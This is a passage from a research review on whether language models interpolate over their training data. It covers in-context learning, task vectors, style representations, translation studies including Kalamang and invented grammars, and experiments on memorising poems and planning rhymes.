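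A task therefore doesn't seem to have a single location in the model, and two prompts for the same task can activate partly different components. Different sets of heads can also work equally well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs deviate from a predicted average. On one task, this method and Todd and colleagues' shared only two of ten heads, yet the best vector from each set scored the same.

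Davidson and colleagues also found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, could perform the tasks when given instruction vectors from models trained to follow instructions. This supports the idea that the base model already contains the programs and that further training mainly teaches it to find them from an instruction.

All of this evidence comes from simple tasks, most of which need only a word or so as an answer. The division between key and input may also be less clean than these results suggest. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally arising task vectors are often weak and mixed with information about the query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, but calls the mechanism poorly understood. If the conjecture is right, models do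 literally blend examples, but they blend those in the prompt rather than documents in the training set.

### Format and correct answers

If examples only help a model identify a task it can already do, it should hardly matter whether their answers are correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Performance generally fell by 5 percentage points or less, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

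The format mattered much more. Most of the benefit of having examples disappeared when Min and colleagues listed only the inputs or only the answers, but much of it survived when they kept the pairing and filled it with irrelevant material. In the most extreme case, a model specially trained to learn from examples got 95% as much improvement from random sentences with random labels as from real examples. Several other models lost between 3 and 16 points when the inputs came from unrelated text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples specify the kind of inputs and answers involved, while the ability to do the task comes from training.

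The Bayesian account explains this quite well. A film review mislabelled "positive" or "negative" is still much more probable in a list of labelled reviews than in almost any other kind of document. The wrong label makes the prompt slightly less likely under that task, but the model can still identify the task from the format.

Later work shows that the result is less general than it looked. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Junyeob Kim and colleagues found that the importance of correct labels varied across experimental settings. Min and colleagues themselves report that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts.

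Random labels are also a weak test, because they contain no pattern that a model could follow. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead, so that every positive example was labelled negative and vice versa. They still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would get 0%. Small models mostly ignored the reversal. But text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5%, so it was following the prompt most of the time. Large models also lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels.

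Small models still struggled with reversed labels in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), matching them on 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about what random guessing would achieve. Wei and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions also made them worse at following reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability, although that training included no reversed labels.

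These results weaken the claim that a prompt only locates a stored task. Probably no training document used "foo" as the label for bad film reviews, so the model must take that pairing from the prompt. A defender of the interpolation view could answer that the stored program is more general, such as "give each new item the label of the examples it most resembles", and that the pairing is one of its inputs. This reply is reasonable and fits Chollet's division of a prompt into a key and inputs. But the more general the stored programs are, the fewer failures the theory can predict, since a general enough program can handle tasks nobody has written down.

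### Whether a style has a region

To use the word "Shakespeare" as an input, a model needs to represent internally what makes a writer's style distinctive. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues found evidence of such representations for novelists in *What's in a prompt?* (2025). They cut novels into short excerpts, ran them through the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and recorded the vector of each excerpt's last token. A simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between two groups could distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy. It did much worse with vectors from early layers or with very short excerpts, so the difference builds up as attention gathers information from the preceding words.

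Given 13 novels to choose from, a small neural network picked the right one 75% of the time. It confused two novels by Woolf with each other at a rate of 44.8%, compared with 2.1% for Woolf and other authors. The rate for the two novels by Melville was only 6.6%, so an author's books do not always share one region.

The classifier could have been responding to a novel's subject matter instead of its style. To check, Sarfati and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, write fiction on the same six topics, and found that a classifier could still distinguish the two models' writing. They also shuffled the tokens in the excerpts from Eliot and Woolf, and accuracy stayed above 90%, which suggests that much of the signal lies in the choice of words. But the signal can't lie only in particular words, because a classifier trained to distinguish Flaubert from Hugo in French did equally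 well on English translations of the same novels.

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, reached a different conclusion about word order. They trained models to attribute single sentences of 20 to 50 words to one of 27 authors, and the best models were right more than half the time. Changing the word order made the models much less accurate. The method may explain part of the disagreement, because Hicke and Mimno trained their models on intact sentences and tested them on altered ones. Their task was also harder, and vocabulary may be enough to separate two novelists but not 27.

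Their study also shows that memorisation can easily be mistaken for a sense of style. All the models did better on novels that had supplied some of the training sentences than on novels withheld from training, and Llama 3 appeared to use information memorised during its original training. Still, the two best models were right about 6.5 times as often as chance on the withheld novels, so they had learned something about the novelists that carried over from one book to another.

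A model that separates styles internally can't necessarily write in them. In these experiments, a separate classifier detects the style in the model's internal representations, and the model itself may make little use of the difference. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* connects style representations to writing more directly. It starts from 1,010 style features, has a language model write texts with those features, and trains a decoder to turn a text's style vector back into an instruction that would produce the style. Much as Chollet does, this treats a prompt as a way to specify a location in a space of styles.

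### Combining a style with a poem

Even if a model represents both Shakespeare's style and the poem well, it still has to combine them without letting one corrupt the other. A model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that overlapping concepts interfere with each other when a task needs both at once, which would explain why models sometimes fail to combine things they can handle separately.

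They measure the overlap with an interference score. For two concepts with one vector each, the score is half the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees, and 0.5 when the vectors point the same way.

In one test, Lu and colleagues used two-step questions, such as "When was the author of *1984* born?" They took one vector from "Who wrote *1984*?" and another from "When was George Orwell born?", and calculated the interference between them. They used this to predict accuracy before the model processed the combined question. They included only cases in which the model could answer both parts. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. This correlation is between averages for groups of questions, so it is less informative about any single question.

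The method also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. For this task, the score measured the overlap between the vector for a fact in English and the main directions of variation in text from the other language. It predicted errors better than the baseline in every case except Chinese on Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's bilingual training may let it represent facts directly in Chinese, without combining separate representations.

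Closeness in latent space helps a model when one word stands in for another, as when a prompt says "buccaneer" instead of "pirate", but it appears to do harm when a task needs two concepts at once. The failures also occurred when the model was familiar with both parts of a question, so familiarity with the parts is not enough to prevent them.

Training data could still be the underlying cause, because it shapes the angles. Lu and colleagues also trained small models on artificial commands that combine words such as "jump" and "twice". Models trained on a larger share of the possible commands spread their concepts out more evenly and combined them more reliably. In these small models, interference predicted errors even after Lu and colleagues checked for simpler causes, such as how often two concepts occurred together. For the large models, the evidence is a correlation, so it does not show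 that changing the angles would prevent the errors.

### Why structured tasks might look easier

There are at least five candidate explanations for why models seem so good at translation, verse and code, and they lead to different predictions.

The form of a prompt may specify the task. "def add(a, b):" leaves almost no doubt about what to write, unlike a request for "something about autumn". If so, most of the gap between structured and unstructured tasks should close when people describe the unstructured ones just as precisely.

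Structured text may also have lower conditional entropy, which would make each token easier to predict. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems are harder to predict than web pages, which is evidence against this for verse, but it could still be true of code.

A less interesting possible explanation is that the internet contains an enormous number of examples of these tasks. If so, a model should do much worse when it writes in a rare programming language or translates a language with little written text, even if that language has a strict grammar.

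The advantage for code could also come from the later stages of training. A computer can run a program and check the output, so developers can reliably reward a model for correct solutions. No comparable check exists for whether a poem is good. If this explanation is right, base models should show a much smaller advantage for code, and the advantage should grow as developers add more training of this kind.

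How people judge the results may also explain some of the difference. Anyone can see that a sonnet has fourteen rhyming lines, and it is easy to mistake correct form for a good poem. If judges make this mistake, the advantage should shrink when expert readers judge the work or when a test measures something other than form. Several of these explanations could be true together, and the combination may differ between translation, poetry and code.

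## Translation

Translation is a good first test because language models can be compared with older, dedicated translation systems, which are trained differently. A dedicated system learns from pairs of matching sentences, often tens of millions of them for two languages such as English and German, and its training directly rewards good translations. A language model learns only to predict the next token. Balashov's *Translation in the Wild* (2025) calls translation "a mere side effect" of this, yet language models compete with dedicated systems for many pairs of languages. If models interpolate over their training text, that text should contain material they can interpolate between when they translate.

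### Translations in the training text

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for translations nobody had deliberately included. They cut the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and found those that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector and paired sentences in different languages whose vectors were close together.

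Only 0.34% of the pieces of training text contained a translated sentence, but the text was so large (780 billion tokens) that this came to more than 30 million pairs of sentences and their translations. Every language had thousands of pairs, and the most common ones had over a million each. The pairs were also of good quality. A dedicated French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A system trained on the same number of standard pairs scored 38.1.

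To measure how much these translations matter, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them. They replaced the translations, about 0.5% of the training examples, with other bilingual text, and tested the models on translating French, German, Italian and Spanish into English with no examples in the prompt. A model with 1 billion parameters fell from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1, while one with 8 billion fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Even after they removed all the non-English text they could detect, the larger model scored 17.3, though it did this well only for languages in the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text had probably slipped through.

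These results make the models' ability to translate less mysterious, since their training data contained plenty of translations. But the larger model depended on them much less, so it must have learned to translate partly from other data. Briakou and colleagues did not retrain PaLM, which is larger still and could depend on translations even less.

They also found that PaLM's translations out of English depended heavily on a single label in the prompt. When they replaced the English name of the target language ("French:") with its own name ("Français:"), the average score rose from 31 to 45 on chrF, a measure like BLEU that compares sequences of characters. Most of the gain came from PaLM answering in the right language, which it did 69% of the time with the English label and 97% with the native one. The difference disappeared when the prompt included five examples. Both results fit Chollet's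 idea of a prompt as an address. However, the English label appeared before translations more often in the training text, so the more familiar prompt worked less well. The native label may work better because it is a clearer sign that the next words will be in that language.

### Local and global learning

Balashov argues that translated pairs cannot fully explain how models learn to translate, because they make up very little of the training text and other text usually separates the matching sentences. His working hypothesis is that models learn in two ways. Local learning uses translations that appear close enough together in the training text for the model to process at once. Global learning uses separate texts in different languages about the same things, such as French and Japanese news reports of one event. He thinks the two build on each other as training moves back and forth between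 such texts.

The circle of months suggests how a model could connect texts that it never processes together. Karkada and colleagues showed that seasonal words are enough to put the English months in order. French writers presumably also mention skiing in December and beaches in August, so the French months should form a similar circle. A model would then need to learn only the translations of two neighbouring months locally to line up the circles, and the other ten would follow from the shape it had learned globally.

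Briakou and colleagues' experiments offer some support. When they removed all the bilingual text they had detected, not just the translations, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 22.4 on the same test, compared with 24.0 with all the data. It seems to have learned most of what it knew about translation from separate texts in each language, although the search could not detect translations of single words or phrases. Comparing languages is less informative, because languages with more text in PaLM's training data also had more translations (a correlation of 0.94).

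If Balashov is right, a model can translate a sentence even if nobody has ever translated one like it, as long as people have written about the subject in both languages. This is a much looser kind of familiarity than Chollet's "direct equivalent", and it would be very hard to check for by searching the training text.

### Representations shared across languages

If a model learns globally, texts with the same meaning should produce similar vectors inside it, whatever their language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers split the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered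 a feature for largeness. The model then expressed the result in the language of the question.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they replaced "opposite" with "synonym", using features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese as well. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or switch the language of the answer, without changing the rest of the task. In the synonym experiment, they had to use about six times the features' normal strength, so they had probably identified only part of the mechanism.

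Languages shared the most features in the middle layers and few in the first and last, where the model processes particular words. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This may be why the larger of Briakou and colleagues' two models needed translations less.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which compares models trained on different mixtures of languages, reports that shared representations formed even without English or any other dominant language. This suggests that the shared representation is not simply English, although most training text is in English and Claude seems to treat English as its default output.

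These results fit Chollet's description of a prompt quite well. The request for an opposite acts as the program key, and the word "small" and the language are inputs. The results fit less well with the idea that each kind of text has its own region of latent space. The French and English prompts are far apart in the first layers, close together in the middle and far apart again at the end, so whether they share a region depends on the layer. The model translates by keeping the meaning fixed and changing the language, not by finding a point halfway between French and English. This could still count as interpolation in the broad sense, but it lets the model combine a meaning and a language that never occurred together in training.

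The combination does not always work, as Lu and colleagues' tests of recalling facts in another language showed.

### Kalamang

A harder test is translating a language that is almost absent from the training text. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any writing online. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether models can learn it from materials in their prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) lists these materials as a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations.

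*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gives the scores for translating from English into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues' system scored 45.8 on chrF, and a linguist doing the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the entire book at once, later scored 59.1. This looks like strong evidence against Chollet's claim that models fail at tasks with no direct equivalent in their training data.

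In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked what the models had learned from the book. Besides its explanations of grammar, the book contains more than a thousand example sentences with translations. Many have a word-by-word key, which might show that "bal" means "dog" and that "sor=at" is "fish" with an ending that marks the object. They separated the examples and word pairs from the explanations, which are more than four times as long, and gave them to the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the results on chrF++, which also takes word order into account.

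| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

Given only the book's examples, the model translated Kalamang into English as well as it did with the whole book, and translated English into Kalamang nearly as well. The scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Differences in that share could account for the remaining gap, and perhaps for much of what the explanations contributed, since they contain Kalamang words too. For translation into Kalamang, a short prompt with five similar examples for each word scored 38.9, higher than the whole book.

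Gemini therefore seems to have translated mainly by finding words and patterns in similar sentences in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues found that the model could still use grammar for other purposes, since it was slightly better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when the prompt included both the examples and a summary of the language's grammatical features.

Training can make a model better at using such materials, as Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026). They gave two small models dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages for a set of rare languages, and trained each model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the correct translations. Reinforcement learning let it write out its reasoning and rewarded it according to its chrF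 score.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning scored 60 and reinforcement learning 52 on the varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, that were included in the training. On Kalamang and four other languages not included in the training, reinforcement learning averaged 27, the model before this training 18, and supervised fine-tuning 9. The supervised model had apparently memorised facts about Romansh and become worse at using a dictionary for other languages.

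Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthened a skill that carried over to other languages. Even so, the grammar passages contributed little. When Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested the model without them, its score for translating into Kalamang fell only from 34.6 to 33.2. Without the dictionary, it fell to 26.3.

### Invented languages

The Kalamang results leave open whether models can translate by following rules when they have no examples to imitate. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested this with pairs of invented languages. A synchronous context-free grammar is a list of rules that each have two halves, one for each language. Some rules pair words, and others set the order of the parts of a sentence. The prompt contained only the rules and a sentence to translate.

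In one prompt, Petty and colleagues ask for a translation of "sirlob rofxew livhuj". The rules pair "sirlob" with "zatpuj", "rofxew" with "tuvrol" and "livhuj" with "vacfaq". They also give the word order, which is subject, verb, object in the first language and the reverse in the second, so the correct answer is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". Because a program made up the words, these languages could not have been in any model's training data. Petty and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

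| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 98% | 95% |
| 837 | 91% | 58% |
| 4,037 | 75% | 8% |
| 8,037 | 49% | 1% |

GPT-5 can translate between languages that have no equivalent in its training data. A defender of the interpolation view could still reply, as with the "foo" and "bar" labels, that the grammar is just an input to a more general program. The result does not refute Chollet's 2025 position either, because he treats reasoning models such as GPT-5 separately. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google without reasoning training, did far worse. The 12-billion-parameter version translated 37% of the sentences correctly when the two languages had the same word order and the grammar was very small. It got none right when the word order differed, although it often chose the right words. Gemma 3 is probably also much smaller than GPT-5, so reasoning may not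 be the only cause of the gap.

GPT-5 went from almost perfect to wrong about half the time as the grammars grew, even though all the invented languages were equally absent from the training text. This is a problem for Chollet's claim that success has nothing to do with complexity. Longer sentences also lowered its accuracy, from 95% at about five words to 73% at about 36. Its most common mistakes were using the wrong word from the new vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. These look like failures to keep track of a long list. The percentages depend on the test, and in a separate experiment with similar grammars of about 8,000 rules, GPT-5 got only 21% right.

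Familiar word orders gave GPT-5 little advantage. With about 4,000 rules, the model scored 46% when translating into object-verb-subject order, which fewer than 1% of the world's languages use, and 47% when translating into English's subject-verb-object order.

Familiar writing systems mattered much more. With grammars of the same size, GPT-5 got 55% right when the target language used the Latin alphabet, 44% for Cyrillic and 38% for Hebrew. When the Hebrew words included vowel marks, which most modern Hebrew text leaves out, it got nothing right, even with the smallest grammars. The rules were no harder, so this is the kind of result the interpolation view predicts. Exact-match scoring may exaggerate the drop to zero, though, because one misplaced mark makes a whole sentence wrong.

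When verbs in either language had to change form to agree with their subjects, GPT-5's accuracy fell to around 40%, even with only 25 rules. But GPT-5-mini, which was much weaker elsewhere, got the same scores as GPT-5 in several of these tests. This suggests that the low scores were partly due to the test sentences, perhaps because some had more than one reasonable answer.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Šnajdr and colleagues' results are more recent but come from models with only 3 and 4 billion parameters.

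### Why translation seems easy

Of the explanations for why models seem so good at structured tasks, the amount of relevant training text has the most support in translation. PaLM's training text contained millions of translations for the most common languages. For the rarest languages, *Translation or Recitation* (2026) attributes much of the variation in scores to how much of a language a model saw in training and how much the test sentences overlap with the training data. The relevant text includes more than translations, and a good dictionary in the prompt can replace some of it.

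A precise prompt helps a model choose the right task, as "Français:" did for PaLM, but it can't provide missing knowledge. A request to translate into Kalamang is just as clear as one to translate into French, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11 without further material.

A source sentence leaves a translator far less choice than someone writing from scratch has, but this low conditional entropy makes translation easy only for a model that can work out what the output should be. In most of Petty and colleagues' tests, the rules allowed only one correct answer, so someone who applied them perfectly would have had no uncertainty, yet GPT-5 still made many mistakes.

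Later training with automatic rewards can improve translation, as it did for Šnajdr and colleagues' models. But PaLM could already translate after learning only to predict text, so this later training does not explain where the ability first came from.

Translation also looks easier than it is partly because of how people and programs judge the results. On the largest grammars, GPT-5-mini scored 44 on chrF++ while translating only 1% of the sentences correctly, so scores in the 30s and 40s for Kalamang may hide many errors. Exact matching would be too strict for Kalamang, since a sentence in a real language usually has several good translations. Errors are even harder to spot for readers who do not know the source language, because language models tend to make mistakes in fluent prose. Without a dictionary or examples, one of Šnajdr and colleagues' models translated a Kalamang sentence that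 means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam sees and hears the sound."

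## Poetry

Being good at poetry can mean reciting existing poems, producing verse in a recognisable form such as a sonnet, or writing something new. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. To recite, a model only needs to have stored the poem. The other two require it to go beyond its training text in some way, so they are better evidence about interpolation.

### Reciting known poems

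In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) asked four models for 240 English-language poems by 60 poets. They counted a poem as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's version was at most 30% of the poem's length.

| What the prompt contained | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| A request with the title and poet | 71 | 9 |
| A request with the first line and poet | 72 | 10 |
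| The first line only | 26 | 4 |

The other two models, GPT-2 and Pythia, recited none. When PaLM received only "I, too, sing America", the opening of a poem by Langston Hughes, it wrote a different poem with phrases from "America the Beautiful", such as "amber waves of grain". When the prompt named Hughes and asked for the poem, PaLM recited it. This fits Chollet's idea of a prompt as an address quite well, because the text was in the model but a vague address led to a mixture of patriotic verse. So a failure to recite a poem doesn't show that it was missing from the training data.

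The best predictor of whether ChatGPT had memorised a poem was the poet's inclusion in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*. The length of the poet's Wikipedia page also helped predict it, while the poet's race, gender and century added little. The anthology may not be the cause, since teachers assign the poets in it and many websites reprint them. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) found in *Speak, Memory* that OpenAI's models had memorised books more thoroughly when passages from them appeared more often on the web.

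Nobody disputes that recitation depends on familiarity. Memorisation matters here mainly because it can distort other tests. Chang and colleagues found that models did much better at other tasks when the questions were about books they had memorised. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, cite their earlier estimate that GPT-4 had memorised 41% of a large sample of poems. A model that correctly identifies a famous poem as a villanelle may be repeating a description from its training data.

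### Sonnets, limericks and quatrains

Walsh and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 5,760 poems in 24 forms and styles, on about 40 subjects, and compared them with 3,692 poems from two poetry websites. All but a few of the GPT-4 sonnets had exactly 14 lines. The human poets kept to that length less consistently, and one wrote a 15-line sonnet that ends with the words "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet".

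The models also defaulted strongly to quatrains, or four-line stanzas, which made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, but only 17% of the human ones. Some of this difference comes from what Walsh and colleagues asked for. Ballads, pantoums, common measure and poems explicitly labelled as quatrains, which all typically use four-line stanzas, made up a sixth of the models' assignments and about an eleventh of the human sample, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

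The models sometimes wrote in their default form instead of the one requested. When asked for a limerick about social commentaries, GPT-4 wrote five quatrains with rhyming pairs of lines. More often, both models wrote several limericks in a row, so the median "limerick" had 25 lines instead of five.

Given an unclear request, a model might fall back on the most common kind of verse in its training text, which is roughly what the interpolation view would predict. For this explanation to hold, the training text would have to contain far more rhymed quatrains than the two websites do. It may well, because the websites favour prestigious poems, while the wider web is full of song lyrics, hymns and greeting-card verse. OpenAI has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

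Later training probably helps models rhyme too. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, trained models directly on human quatrains and found that many of the models' poems did not rhyme enough. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found that models trained to follow instructions rhymed better than base models of the same size. But base models already have some ability to rhyme, which a suitable prompt can bring out. In Jacopin (2026), *Planning or Improvisation?*, small base models never rhymed after a bare prompt, but did so 78% of the time when the prompt contained most of a short rhyming poem.

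### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that writes one token at a time could wait until the end of a line to look for a rhyme, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same kind of features as in Anthropic's translation experiments. They asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most probable second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

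Tracing the features that led to the word "rabbit" showed that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features later made "rabbit" more probable at the end of the line.

Next, they changed the features to see whether the model relied on them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and chose different words leading up to it. They also suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

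The planned ending, "rabbit", influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.

Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymed, but it still made sense. One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

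These experiments are convincing for the poems in question, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

Tests on other models have given mixed results. Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took a model's average vector for lines with one rhyme, subtracted its average for lines with another, and added the difference to the vector at the end of a couplet's first line. In one couplet about a house of "reddish brick", the model's original second line had the house standing for years "enduring every trick". After the change, the model preferred "enduring sun and rain".

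Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in the second line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. They concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the second, but the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than those in the original line did. These models usually seem to write most of the line freely, then retrieve the required sound from the first line as the end approaches.

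Where researchers intervene also matters. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme whether or not a model plans, so changing its vector is a bit like giving the model a different first line. Changing the vector at the line break is a better test of whether the model has already prepared the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced that vector with one from a poem with another rhyme. Gemma 3 27B then produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, so these models didn't use the rhyme information at the line break, although a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from their vectors there.

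Jacopin ran similar tests on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one of them, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but did not carry over the rhyme. He regards this as a limit on where the original result applies, not a refutation. Only some models therefore seem to plan a rhyme at the line break, and size alone does not explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed no sign of such planning.

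### Whether planning counts against interpolation

Planning is strong evidence against the idea that a model chooses each word only because it often follows the previous few, but much weaker evidence against Chollet's view. His vector programs can be any learned transformation, including one that selects a rhyme and writes a line that leads to it. The training text contains many couplets in which the ending constrains the middle, so a model that represents the ending early should be better at predicting the middle. The rhymes in these experiments, such as "brick" and "trick", were also ones that poets have used many times.

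Some of Hanna and Ameisen's results support Chollet. Their largest model did plan in a simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it represented "accountant" early enough to choose "an" instead of "a". They suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, and learn it sooner for common tasks. Separately learned habits fit Chollet's emphasis on familiarity better than a general ability to plan would. However, Hanna and Ameisen also think that a task's complexity affects whether a model plans, while Chollet says complexity has nothing to do with success.

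The experiments rule out a cruder view, in which the prompt fixes a point in latent space and the model writes whatever text lies nearby. Lindsey and colleagues changed the ending while keeping the first line, and the model wrote a new sentence that suited both. A rhyming task built from invented words and sounds, with the rules given only in the prompt, would be a harder test of Chollet's view, but none of these experiments tried one.

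### Whether verse is easier to predict

Scheibner and colleagues found poems harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, although rhyme and metre seem to leave a poet less choice and so might be expected to lower the conditional entropy of verse. Predictions of the other texts kept improving as the context grew to thousands of characters, while those of the poems seemed to level off.

A line of verse can be less predictable than a line of prose even if it rhymes. As an invented example, suppose each word in an eight-word line of prose carries 8 bits of uncertainty, or 64 bits in total. In verse, a rhyme might reduce the last word to 3 bits, but if unusual vocabulary and word order raise the other seven words to 9 bits each, the line carries 66 bits. Rhyme restricts only one word in each line, while the poet's other choices can affect all of them. Scheibner and colleagues averaged over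 whole poems, so their figures don't show how predictable the rhyming words were.

High entropy might even help a model write verse. The measurements show how hard it is to guess the word a particular poet chose, but a model writing its own poem can use any word that works. Readers also accept odd phrases in a poem that they would call mistakes in a translation.

### How much of the text is new

Chen and colleagues tested for novelty by looking for copied passages in the output of 36 models that they had trained on English or German verse. They generated 1,000 quatrains with each model, compared whole quatrains, couplets and single lines with the training poems, and counted close matches as copies. No model copied a whole quatrain, and at most 0.15% of a model's couplets were copies. For single lines, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 8.7%. Larger models usually copied more than smaller ones of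 the same type. Copying fell when the researchers labelled the training poems with their rhyme and metre, by an average of about 1.5 percentage points for single lines.

*Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) describes a similar test on general text, which checked whether runs of 13 tokens appeared in two million training documents. About 2.7% of runs in human-written text not used for training did, compared with 0.42% of runs in the output of a conventional language model trained on the same data. The human figure may be higher because people reuse quotations and standard phrases. The model's outputs were still less varied than human writing by two measures of how much texts resemble each other.

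These results show that models don't usually assemble text from long copied passages. They don't show that the ideas or methods are new, because a random string of words would score even better. They are also consistent with interpolation, which is supposed to produce text that nobody has written.

### Less variety than the training text

If a model reproduced its training text's probabilities perfectly, its outputs would be as varied as that text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested whether models' outputs are that varied, using three families of open models whose training data is available. They took openings of three to five tokens from the data and had the models add two to four more. Their main measure can be read as the effective number of different continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings.

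| Model family | Training text | Tokens drawn from the model's probabilities | Most probable token every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

The models' output was less varied than their training text, even with sampling from their full probability distributions. Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models, so post-training can't explain all of the loss of variety. The interpolation view doesn't clearly predict this result. Fitting a smooth surface to the data might remove rare continuations, but blending neighbouring texts could just as well add new ones. The test also covers only a few tokens at a time, and a whole poem could vary in other ways.

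Chatbots show a much greater loss of variety. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used plain requests such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the same 11 words. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

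Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words. They could do this for OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model family, because its training data is public. The table gives each word's frequency per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
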